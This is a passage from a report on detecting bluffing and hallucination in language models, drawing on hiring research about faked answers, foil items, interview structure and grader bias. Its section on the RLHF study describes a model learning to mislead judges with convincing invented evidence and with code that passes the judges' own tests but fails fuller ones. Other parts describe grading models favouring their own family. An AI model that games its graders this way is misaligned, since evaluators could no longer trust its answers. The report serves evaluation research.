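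The second study was an experiment in which 252 people answered the same questionnaires twice, once honestly and once as if they were applying for a job as an accounts clerk. When they answered as applicants, claiming bias rose by 0.75 standard deviations on a list relevant to the job, with foils such as "solvency matrices", and by 0.43 on a list of academic subjects. Their bias as applicants on the job-relevant list had a correlation of 0.39 with how much they improved their personality scores for the job. The correlation was about zero for their bias on the same list when they answered honestly.

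This supports the team's explanation, but probably doesn't account for all of the conflict. Even the academic list, which was irrelevant to the job, had a correlation of 0.27 with faking in this experiment, so relevance alone would not explain results as weak as Feeney and Goffin's.

In the third study, online workers answered a questionnaire about politics for what they thought was ordinary research. Three weeks later, the researchers invited them to apply for a well-paid task that required political knowledge. The application included the same questions, and claiming bias rose by 0.38 standard deviations. The researchers then "hired" everyone who applied, and 259 people did the work.

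The job was to give opinions on eight political proposals, with a $1 bonus for each opinion. The researchers asked the workers to skip any proposal they didn't know enough about and not to look anything up. One proposal, for "comprehensive sortition oversight", was nonsense, but 27% of the workers gave an opinion on it, compared with about 5% of a small pilot group who received a flat fee. Workers who had overclaimed more in their applications were more likely to give an opinion on it, even after the researchers controlled for how much each worker had overclaimed when nothing was at stake.

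But accuracy, the ability to tell foils from real items, predicted the quality of people's opinions on four real but obscure proposals, and overclaiming did not. An employer, or someone choosing a model, would want both measures, because overclaiming gave some indication of who would break the rules for money and accuracy indicated who would do better work.

### Invented names and terms for language models

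Researchers who test language models have mostly reinvented this method. They usually ask a model to describe the invented thing instead of asking whether it is familiar.

In *HalluLens*, an early large test of this kind, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by swapping words between real names, then checked them against databases of real ones. One prompt asked for more information about an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*. They also used language models to generate fictional businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse, and removed any that turned up in a web search. Models often recognised names they had generated themselves, so two models generated names and a third combined them.

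*HalluLens* also includes real questions based on Wikipedia and reports how often models declined to answer them. With both figures, we can apply the formulas used for people to models. In the next table, H is the share of real questions that a model tried to answer, and F is the share of invented things that it accepted as real. We calculated the last two columns from the published rates.

| Model | Tried to answer real questions | Accepted invented things | Accuracy | Claiming bias |
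|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 42% | 1.93 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43% | 7% | 1.31 | −0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 86% | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 13% | 0.16 | −1.04 |

The small Llama model accepted only 13% of the invented things, compared with 42% for GPT-4o, but it also declined 83% of the real questions, so it barely distinguished between the two. GPT-4o overclaimed far more but was the best of the four at telling real from invented. The comparison is rough because the real and invented questions covered different subjects, and because a model can attempt a question without knowing the answer. GPT-4o got 45% of its attempted answers wrong. All four models date from 2024, so the table is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current models.

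In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built a much larger collection of more than 60,000 invented terms and names. To make a term, their program replaces about half the words in a real one with real words from other terms or blends of two words. For example, it turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". To make a name, the program joins a common pattern, such as "Methods in", to a rarer phrase, such as "Intelligent Human".

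The program then searches for each result in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, books, academic papers and code. It discards any result that appears there. Two fluent English speakers rated the remaining terms about as plausible as rare real ones. They found the invented names plausible too, but vaguer than real names.

The researchers asked models directly whether each thing existed, and also asked questions that assumed it did. They counted every reply that didn't abstain as a hallucination. The table shows hallucination rates for invented terms.

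| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |

GPT-OSS seldom said that an invented term existed when asked directly, but it gave a meaning more than half the time when asked what such a term meant. A questionnaire that asks models what they are familiar with, like those used with people, could therefore greatly underestimate how much models make up in ordinary use, where few users first ask whether a thing exists. Evaluators who use foils should include questions that assume the foils exist.

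Jung and Gonen found no simple way to predict which models would do well. The largest models in the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families hallucinated more than some smaller ones. A medical version of Gemma had a hallucination rate of 47% on medical terms, compared with 90% for the general version, but medical and legal models based on Mistral did worse than the original. So training in a subject doesn't reliably help a model detect fake terms in that subject.

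Few real users ask about entermolecule chemistry, so a high score on such questions would matter little if it did not predict how models answer questions about real things. Models did behave similarly when asked about rare real things. Across 64 combinations of model, question and type of item, the abstention rate for invented things had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate for rare things and 0.32 with the rate for common things. Foils therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for obscure facts, which evaluators find hard to collect and check in large numbers.

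### BullshitBench

Users may also ask questions that use real words but make no sense. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, consists of such questions. Its second version has 100, with 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. The project's description, *bullshit benchmark*, lists techniques such as the "plausible nonexistent framework" and the "misapplied mechanism".

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade each answer. Each model gives 2 points if the answer clearly rejects the question's premise, 1 if it raises doubts but still goes along with the premise, and 0 if it accepts the nonsense. The final score is the average of the three grades.

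Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, gives the share of each model's answers in spring 2026 that clearly rejected the nonsense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 91%, followed by other Claude models. Qwen 3.5 scored 78%, one version of Grok 4.20 scored 67%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 48%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 2%. Several of these companies have since released newer models, so the ranking may have changed. Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably raise their scores, and it lowered the scores of several model families.

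Ashita Orbis' critique *BullshitBench v2* argues that the test measures a style of refusal as well as the ability to detect nonsense. One legal question concerned the "Fiduciary Intensity" of passages in a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring system around it. The reply identified at least part of the problem, but all three graders gave it 0, the same score as a reply that identified none of it.

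To see how often this happened, Ashita Orbis looked for phrases such as "not a real concept" in about 3,200 answers with the lowest grade, and found them in 6%. The true share is probably higher, because the same search found such phrases in only a third of the answers that had clearly rejected the nonsense. Giving the 6% partial credit would raise the average for Anthropic's models only from 1.35 to 1.36 on the scale from 0 to 2, and the average for OpenAI's from 0.77 to 0.78. Even three times that change would leave the gap between the two companies almost as wide.

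The critique may also explain part of the puzzling effect of reasoning. The grading instructions are to judge whether the answer outweighs the objection, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Reasoning tended to make Claude's answers shorter and other models' answers longer, and models whose answers grew longer tended to lose points. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rejected one question when it answered without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the question "magnificent" and answered it at length, drawing on theories from psychology. Ashita Orbis thinks the second answer shows deeper understanding, but it's hard to see why, since the question still made no sense.

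In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Gostev answers this kind of criticism by arguing that a disclaimer doesn't amount to rejecting a false premise. His argument is a good one for evaluators concerned with capability bluffing. A lawyer who mentions that "fiduciary intensity" isn't a standard term and then hands over a table of intensity scores still gives the client the impression that it can be measured. But the label "detection rate" on some of the benchmark's charts is misleading, because a low score doesn't prove that a model failed to notice the nonsense.

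The graders also introduce error. According to Arena, they agree on about 80% of answers. Ashita Orbis found that GPT-5.2 gave OpenAI's models 0.26 points more on average than the other two graders did, while Claude showed no sign of favouring Anthropic's models. Averaging three graders' scores reduces such a preference but doesn't remove it.

A more serious limitation is that all 100 questions are nonsense. A model that rejected every question would score 100%. BullshitBench thus measures something like a false-alarm rate but not a hit rate. Adding 100 strange but sensible questions would show whether Claude's lead comes from better judgement or from a greater tendency to object.

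### Making foils that work

Once foils are published, they can end up in a model's training data. In *Assessing the nature of large language models*, Speed (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the questionnaire by Paulhus and colleagues, and the model got a perfect score twice. Speed had wanted to learn how readily the model made things up, and dropped the questionnaire because it evidently couldn't show that. The model may have seen the questionnaire in training, although Speed thought this was not a major concern because many of the tests in the study were hard to find.

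But a model can get a perfect score without a leak. The real items came from a list of things that educated people should know, and nearly all of them will appear many times in the training data of a model trained on much of the internet. The foils then stand out because they are unfamiliar. The questionnaire is hard for people partly because they have forgotten, or never learned, many of the real items. To make it hard for models too, evaluators need real items that are almost as obscure as the foils. Employers have a related problem, since an applicant who let GPT-3.5 fill in the questionnaire would have looked both very knowledgeable and perfectly honest.

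Evaluators can avoid leaks by making new foils for each test, and both *HalluLens* and *PhantomBench* include a method for this. They then have to check that the foils don't match anything real. A search of Dolma can miss things that exist only offline or that were named after 2023, when the collection ends. An invented name can also become real later, for example if someone founds a Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival, one of the names in *PhantomBench*. Human authors also make mistakes, and the sample items that Dunlop and colleagues published include "crowd sourcing" as a foil and "randomized digital arrays" as a real item, presumably because someone swapped the two.

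If a model can search the web, questions about things that do not exist test whether it searches and whether it draws the right conclusion from an empty result. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often search before answering and that finding nothing helps them abstain. Testing with search may tell a buyer what they need to know if the model will have web access at work, but a hospital that keeps its models offline for privacy should test them without it. Even with search, rare things that do exist remain a risk, because a few poor results can be enough to encourage a wrong answer.

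Testing with only a few foils leaves the false-alarm rate uncertain. If a model rejects all 20 foils, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. It would have to reject about 300 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The accuracy formula also doesn't give a finite result when F is 0, because z(0) is infinite, so analysts usually adjust the counts slightly first.

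Even a well-made foil can cause an honest mistake. In earlier work, Dunlop and other colleagues concluded that people often claim foils because memory errors make something new feel familiar. "Mozilla Lightstream", a foil from the accounts clerk study, sounds like other products by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Sortition is a real word for choosing officials by lot, so a worker might sincerely have supported "comprehensive sortition oversight" as a way to let randomly chosen citizens watch over politicians.

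Under this report's definition, a model that describes a foil confidently is bluffing even if it is only confused, because it still gives a false impression of knowledge. But the evaluator may want to know the cause in order to fix the problem. One way to find out is to copy the third study by Dunlop and colleagues and ask about the same foils twice, once in a neutral setting and once as part of a selection decision. Mistakes that appear in both settings suggest confusion, and extra claims in the selection setting suggest that the stakes affect the model's answers. The evaluator should use separate conversations so that the model can't refer to its earlier answers.

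A reply that declines to describe a foil may still contain a bluff. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that their grading model had counted as abstentions. Of these, 23 contained specific claims about something related, such as a real concept that the user might have meant. The researchers checked these claims and found false or invented information in 11 replies. All 11 had passed because the grading model had to decide only whether each reply abstained.

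## How polished answers sway interviewers and graders

Even graders who judge whether an answer is good, and not just whether the model gave one, can mistakenly reward fluent writing, a confident tone or tidy formatting.

### Job interviews

Applicants' self-presentation can also sway interviewers. Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi (2009), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, pooled studies of how applicants present themselves through appearance, impression management, and verbal and nonverbal behaviour. Impression management correlated at 0.47 with interviewers' ratings, so in a random pair of applicants, the one who does more of it gets the higher rating about 66% of the time. It correlated less strongly with later job performance. Self-presentation had a particularly strong effect in unstructured interviews, and the results were similar in experiments and real interviews.

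Honest impression management, such as describing a real success vividly, helps the interviewer, but an applicant who takes credit for a colleague's success is faking. Interviewers could discount faking if they could detect it, but Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina (2014), in *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews*, warn that interviewers may be too confident that they can.

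*Honest And Deceptive Impression Management In The Employment Interview* reports five experiments in which the same researchers tested this. They asked 246 professional and 270 novice interviewers to mark impression management as they watched interview videos. The interviewers often missed it, especially when it was deceptive. Experience made no difference, perhaps because interviewers rarely find out whether an applicant's story was true. The interviewers' ratings were still related to who they believed was using these tactics, so an interviewer who marks down suspected fakers may penalise the wrong people.

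Interviewers can give deceptive answers lower ratings even if they don't consciously detect the deception. Roth, Klehe and Willhardt (2021), in *Liar, Liar, Pants on Fire*, found that more plausible answers got higher ratings, and that honest impression management made answers more plausible while deceptive impression management made them less so. A language model's false answers may not seem less plausible, because the model can write a false account as fluently as a true one. In the study by Sadi and colleagues, for example, hedging was a very weak sign of error.

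It is also unclear how much self-presentation harms the validity of interviews, and Melchers, Ingold and colleagues note that the evidence is limited. As with faking on personality tests, the harm depends on whether the people who do it are also better workers. Findings by Barrick and colleagues suggest that they are, but only to a limited extent.

### Public votes and style control

Arena ranks AI models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the gap between their strengths.

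LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that started Arena, added style to the calculation:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + w·s))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, s is the difference in style between their answers (for example, how much longer A's answer is), and w is the weight voters give that difference. A computer estimates the strengths and weights together from all the votes.

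Suppose A and B are equally strong, the weight is 0.3 and the style difference is 2. The exponent is then −0.6, and A wins 1/(1 + e^−0.6), or about 65%, of the votes. On Arena's scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, a ranking that ignored style would put A about 104 points ahead of B.

LMSYS measured length differences relative to the combined length of the two answers, so an extra 20 tokens matters a lot if the other answer has 20 tokens but hardly at all if it has 500. After standardising the measures, the weight was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for lists, headers and bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers usually contain more lists.

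The next table shows how the adjustments changed the overall ranks of five models in August 2024.

| Model | Unadjusted | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini had tied for sixth place, but after both adjustments they ranked 4th, 11th and 18th. The top model remained first, so style didn't fully explain the rankings.

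Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and emotional tone to the style control calculation. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

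A second public leaderboard had similar results. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than its rival and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 shorter. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that users associated the wait with careful thought. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

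All these analyses are observational, so they can't prove that style caused the votes. Longer answers may win partly because they are better. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and more useful.

### The dispute over Arena's scores

Developers can also take advantage of voters' tastes by testing several versions of a model and publishing the one that voters like best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4. They argued that Arena let a few favoured companies do this without disclosing the other scores.

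Choosing the highest of several scores selects for luck as well as quality. To demonstrate this, the team submitted two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena disputed much of the paper. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It also objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in a simulation where private testing raised scores by 100 points. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 for 20 variants in another. Arena calculated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes come in.

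Arena is right that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error, but Singh and colleagues argue that a developer can publish the lucky score. The margin of about 21 points either way implies a standard error of about 11. If a developer tested 27 identical models with that much uncertainty, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. That is far less than 100 points, but enough to pass several close rivals until new votes correct the score.

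New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from suiting voters' tastes. Arena argues that testing helps developers find their best models, but the version voters prefer may be the most cheerful one. Singh and colleagues also trained a model on varying amounts of Arena data. The data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a test with Arena-style prompts, but had limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that a model grades Arena-Hard, so the result is weak evidence about human votes.

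Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. Arena did agree to label a model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes, if its developer tested more than ten versions in parallel before release.

### Human judges who take their time

Arena's voters can be hasty, but more careful judges can also accept wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a "reward model", which is usually another model trained to predict people's ratings.

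The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and gave them three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each computer program and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers paid more for correct judgements. The table shows how often the judges accepted the model's wrong answers before and after its training.

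| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 47% | 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

After training, judges approved the model's answers more often, although the share of correct answers hardly improved. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that passed the judges' own tests but failed a fuller set of tests.

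A later re-examination casts doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward model did not see the passages at all. The model being trained could therefore learn little beyond how to make its answers sound correct.

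They repeated one of the reading experiments with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer showed any sign of gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. They did not repeat the part with human judges, or either of the other two experiments. In a version of the post titled *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original researchers reply that many companies also cut long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check it.

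The criticism seriously weakens the claim about standard training, but the judges still accepted many more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another. The experiment also suggests that developers are more likely to end up with a model that bluffs persuasively if its graders cannot check its answers.

Feedback may make human judges more sceptical. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer tricky questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with a model. Some students got a model that always argued for the right answer, and others got one that always argued for the wrong one. When the students learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate model 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without feedback,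 the accurate model persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. The researchers chose questions that people find hard, and an earlier group got only 47% right when choosing between two options. Evaluators grading a model that knows more than they do are in a similar position. The experiment suggests that evaluators should practise on answers already known to be right or wrong, and see how they did, before grading new ones.

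### Models as graders

Models used as graders can be more sensitive to presentation than people are. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five of them pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other formatted in markdown, a simple code for headings, lists and bold text. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human judges preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. The order of the answers, which had influenced earlier grading models, made almost no difference.

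Fluent reasoning can also make a wrong answer more convincing to a grading model. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) tested grading models on answers accompanied by their reasoning, with and without unrelated facts interrupting it. Almost all the models accepted a much smaller share of answers when the reasoning was interrupted. Weaker models were generally easier to mislead with reasoning, while stronger ones were more selective.

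Researchers have found several other biases:

- *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier findings that fake references and rich formatting sway both models and people, and that reward models favour longer answers.
- Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, asked crowd workers, experts and models to compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that factual errors could cost an answer less than being too short or ungrammatical.
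- *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites evidence that grading models favour their own model family, as GPT-5.2 did on BullshitBench.

Another possible bias is a preference for specific details such as numbers and technical terms, one of several biases that *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests. This preference would especially help a bluffing model, which can easily invent such details. To separate each bias from the effect of length, the researchers excluded pairs in which the answer people rejected was more than twice as long as the one they chose.

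These biases can make a leaderboard misleading even when its grader is consistent. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared grading models' preferences with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation.

Employers now use software to score interviews too. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) reviews nearly 20 studies of machine learning in hiring. The software's scores agree with human ratings about as well as human raters agree with each other, with a correlation of around 0.60. The scores also predict job performance about as well as mental ability tests do, with a validity of about 0.20 before statistical corrections.

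Campion argues that software may be more reliable than people because it treats every candidate consistently. But a system trained on human ratings can also learn to reward whatever impressed the raters, including polish, so its agreement with them doesn't show that it is harder to fake. Testing that requires comparing how much applicants can raise their scores under each method. *Can Interviewees Fake Out AI?* (2025) sets out to do this for self-reports, human ratings and AI ratings. Campion also warns that any written account from a candidate may now come from a chatbot, so an employer may be using one language model to score text written by another.

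### Remedies

The simplest remedy is blind grading, which hides who wrote each answer. It matters more for model graders than for human graders, according to *The human-authorship halo* (2025), in which both chose between literary passages by a human writer and by GPT-4. Swapping the author labels shifted people's choices by the equivalent of about 14 percentage points and models' choices by about 34. But style can still influence blind graders. Length and tone sway Arena's voters even though they don't know which models they are comparing.

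Reference answers help more directly because the grader can check the content instead of judging how plausible it sounds, but their quality matters. In a pilot for the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, while the benchmark had about 34 per problem. Many important tasks, such as advising on a business plan, have no reference answer.

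Graders can also score content and style separately. For example, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) asked models to turn data into text, then had grading models rate how faithful and fluent each text was. When rating fluency, the graders saw none of the data except the names, so factual errors were less likely to affect the score. An evaluator worried about bluffing could do the reverse by giving the content grader a plain list of the answer's claims instead of the original prose.

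Statistical adjustment works for public votes, where nobody can control what voters see. But it requires many votes, and it only removes the effects of features that someone thought to measure. LMSYS's first version didn't adjust for emojis, for instance. If developers know which features the formula covers, they can look for others that voters like.

Before choosing a remedy, evaluators can measure how much style affects their own graders. They could take 50 answers, rewrite each in a plainer style without changing its content, and have the graders score both versions without being told that the answers are paired. Because only the style differs within each pair, this test can isolate its effect, whereas the analyses of public votes leave the cause uncertain. A grader who gives the polished versions a full extra point on a ten-point scale should not decide between models that are half a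 point apart.

### When good writing is part of the job

Someone might object that good writing is itself an ability. A tutor who explains a proof clearly is better than one who explains it confusingly, and an answer may be long because it includes a step the student needs. An adjustment that removes all effects of style would treat the better tutor's skill as bias.

Based on LMSYS's weight of 0.249 for length, adjusting for length lowers a model's score by roughly 43 points if its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals'. If half of voters' preference for length reflects useful explanation, the adjustment removes about 22 points that the model earned through real skill. LMSYS's data can't show how much of the preference actually reflects useful explanation.

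The objection is weaker for some features than for others. Scale AI noticed that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models often answered without markdown, which tended to lower their ranking. A developer could probably fix that with one line of instructions. A long wait isn't a writing skill either, although the model may have used the time to think. Invented statistics make an answer more persuasive but less useful, so an evaluator should never give credit for them.

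In their advice about personality tests, Tett and Simonet say that an employer who values social skill should measure it separately. Evaluators can likewise report separate scores for accuracy and clarity and let each customer decide how to weigh them. A school choosing a tutor might weigh them equally, while a company that feeds a model's answers straight into a database does not need the clarity score.

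## Structured interviews and follow-up questions

An evaluator who scores accuracy and clarity separately still has to decide what to ask and what counts as a good answer. In a structured interview, the employer decides both before meeting any candidate, which leaves a charming candidate less room to steer the conversation. Structured interviews have an average validity of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones.

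### The parts of structure

*The Structured Employment Interview* (Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the research using a list of 15 components of interview structure and counted how many of 104 interviews described in research from 1997 to 2010 used each one. The table shows nine of the components and the error each should reduce.

| Part of structure | Error it should reduce | Share of interviews |
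|---|---|---|
| Questions based on an analysis of the job | Testing things the job doesn't need | 71% |
| The same questions for everyone | Some candidates getting easier questions | 74% |
| Questions about past behaviour or specific situations | Vague self-praise that anyone could offer | 78% |
| Limits on follow-up questions | Some candidates getting more help | 27% |
| A separate rating for each answer | One impression colouring the whole score | 71% |
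| Anchored rating scales | Raters applying different standards | 66% |
| Several interviewers | One rater's quirks deciding the result | 45% |
| No discussion of candidates between interviews | One rater's opinion spreading to the others | 4% |
| Combining ratings by formula | Raters weighting the same answers differently | 11% |

The other six parts are longer interviews, withholding outside information from interviewers, saving the candidate's questions for the end, taking notes, using the same interviewers for every candidate, and training them. The average interview used about six of the 15 parts, although some articles may not have described everything the interviewers did.

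An anchored scale describes what an answer at each level looks like. In a meta-analysis of 19 studies of questions about past behaviour, interviews with anchored scales had a validity of 0.35 before corrections, compared with 0.26 for those without. This difference raises the chance of picking the better of two random candidates from about 58% to 61%. Another study found that, with anchored scales, job experts rated answers no better than other people did.

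Structured interviews need structured scoring as well as structured questions. In an experiment on bias against overweight candidates, structured questions reduced the bias, but it disappeared only when the scoring was structured too. Many AI evaluations structure only the questions, giving every model the same prompts but letting voters or grading models pick whichever answer they prefer.

Even highly structured interviews reward some self-presentation. Verbal impression management correlated with interviewers' ratings at 0.27 in loosely structured interviews and 0.17 in highly structured ones. Part of the remaining correlation may be fair, since the measure includes candidates who describe real achievements well.

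### Past behaviour and hypothetical situations

Structured interviews mostly use two types of question. A past-behaviour question asks what the candidate did, for example when colleagues opposed one of their ideas. A situational question asks what the candidate would do if that happened. In one meta-analysis, past-behaviour questions had a validity of 0.31 and situational questions 0.26, again before corrections. Situational questions seem to measure job knowledge or mental ability, while past-behaviour questions draw more on experience.

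The inventors of situational questions wanted each one to contain a dilemma, so that the desired answer would not be obvious. For example, they asked sawmill workers to choose between going to work and caring for a sick relative. Many later researchers left the dilemma out, and by 2014 nobody had tested whether including one reduces faking.

Past-behaviour questions are awkward for a language model that starts every conversation afresh, because it has no past work to remember. If asked about a time it found an error in a company's accounts, it can truthfully say only that it can't recall one. Any story would be invented, so an evaluator could use the question as a foil. For an agent with stored records of its earlier work, the same question has a real answer that can be checked. Situational questions work for either kind of model, but they show only whether it knows what a good accountant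 would do, and it may act differently.

Candidates also post interview questions online. Levashina and colleagues point out that structured interviews are particularly vulnerable to such leaks because they use a small, predetermined set of questions. Evaluators of AI models can keep the form of a question and change its details for each test.

Small changes in format can affect answers too. Orji (2025), in *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees' experience*, studied interviews in which candidates record answers to preset questions with no interviewer present. This is probably the closest human equivalent of a model answering a fixed prompt. Candidates did better with a three-minute limit than with one or five minutes. Wording that encouraged them to describe their best performance raised their scores, but preparation time did not. Models being compared should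 therefore get identical instructions and length limits.

### How candidates fake in interviews

Observers can't see whether a candidate intends to deceive. Levashina and Campion, in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007), therefore asked candidates to report their own faking anonymously, on a scale from 1 ("to no extent") to 5 ("to a very great extent"). Their questionnaire covers four kinds of faking:

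- exaggeration, such as overstating one's responsibilities in an earlier job
- invention, which includes claiming skills one lacks or borrowing other people's experiences
- concealment, such as leaving out problems in a past job
- insincere ingratiation, such as pretending to share the interviewer's views

In one study, 85 students completed a questionnaire about faking within a day of a real interview. About 99% reported some faking, 80% reported some form of invention, and 34% had borrowed someone else's experience or achievement. The paper's often-cited finding that over 90% of candidates fake appears to include anyone who admitted to even slight faking. The average score for invention was 1.62, below the score of 2 that meant "to a little extent".

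Inventing seemed to improve candidates' chances. The researchers estimated that a candidate at a first interview who neither invented nor concealed anything had a 31% chance of a second interview or an offer. Inventing "to a little extent" raised the estimate to 77%, while concealing to the same extent lowered it to 11%. They advise caution because these estimates come from a small sample and don't account for other possible influences. But in a later study of mock interviews, candidates who invented more got lower ratings.

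Weak candidates may still fake well enough to benefit. In *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, Buehl and Melchers (2017) surveyed 222 people and put another 108 through a simulated interview. Personality and attitudes to faking were related to who faked, but they found no evidence that intelligence or social skill made faking more successful. But a study of 108 people could easily miss a modest effect.

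*A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) likewise concludes that most applicants fake at least a little. According to *Thou Shalt not Lie!*, employers also use interviews to attract applicants, and anti-faking measures that applicants dislike may undermine that purpose.

### Whether follow-up questions expose bluffing

Hagemeister and Venz (2009) cite an experiment by Levashina and Campion that contradicts the reasoning behind many interviewers' belief that probing exposes bluffers. As Hagemeister and Venz describe it, the reasoning is that candidates who know follow-up questions are coming will not dare to fake.

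In that experiment, 151 students had a practice interview as part of a careers course, with a grade at stake. Each student answered ten past-behaviour questions or ten situational ones, plus four general questions. Interviewers either asked no follow-ups or asked a stock one, such as "Why?" or "Could you please elaborate?", after every question. The students then reported anonymously how much they had faked. The table shows the averages on the five-point scale.

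| Type of question | No follow-ups | Follow-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | 1.41 | 1.83 |
| Situational | 1.65 | 1.98 |

Students who were asked follow-up questions reported more faking, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, although Levashina and Campion had expected follow-ups to reduce it. Situational questions were also associated with more faking than past-behaviour questions, by about a third of a standard deviation. The type of question made no clear difference to outright invention, but follow-ups raised its average from 1.22 to 1.52.

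The researchers talked to the students afterwards and learned that the students had taken the follow-up questions as hints about what mattered to the interviewer. Campion explains in a Purdue University press release that candidates then exaggerate or conceal things to give the answer they think the interviewer wants.

The experiment measured how much students faked but not how often interviewers noticed, so follow-ups might both provoke more faking and expose more of it. Students who got follow-ups probably talked for longer, which gave them more opportunities to fake. A candidate has little reason to fear "Could you please elaborate?", because the answer needn't include anything the interviewer could check. The experiment is good evidence against relying on generic follow-ups, but it provides little evidence about specific ones whose answers someone verifies.

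By 2014, hardly anyone else had studied how follow-up questions affect faking, so Levashina and colleagues could only suggest which ones might reduce it: harder questions ("What would you do if this course of action does not work?"), requests for someone who can confirm the story, and requests for numbers, such as the size of the team. Until there is better evidence, they recommend that interviewers plan neutral follow-ups, use them equally with all candidates, and ask them only when an answer is clearly inadequate or the candidate is shy.

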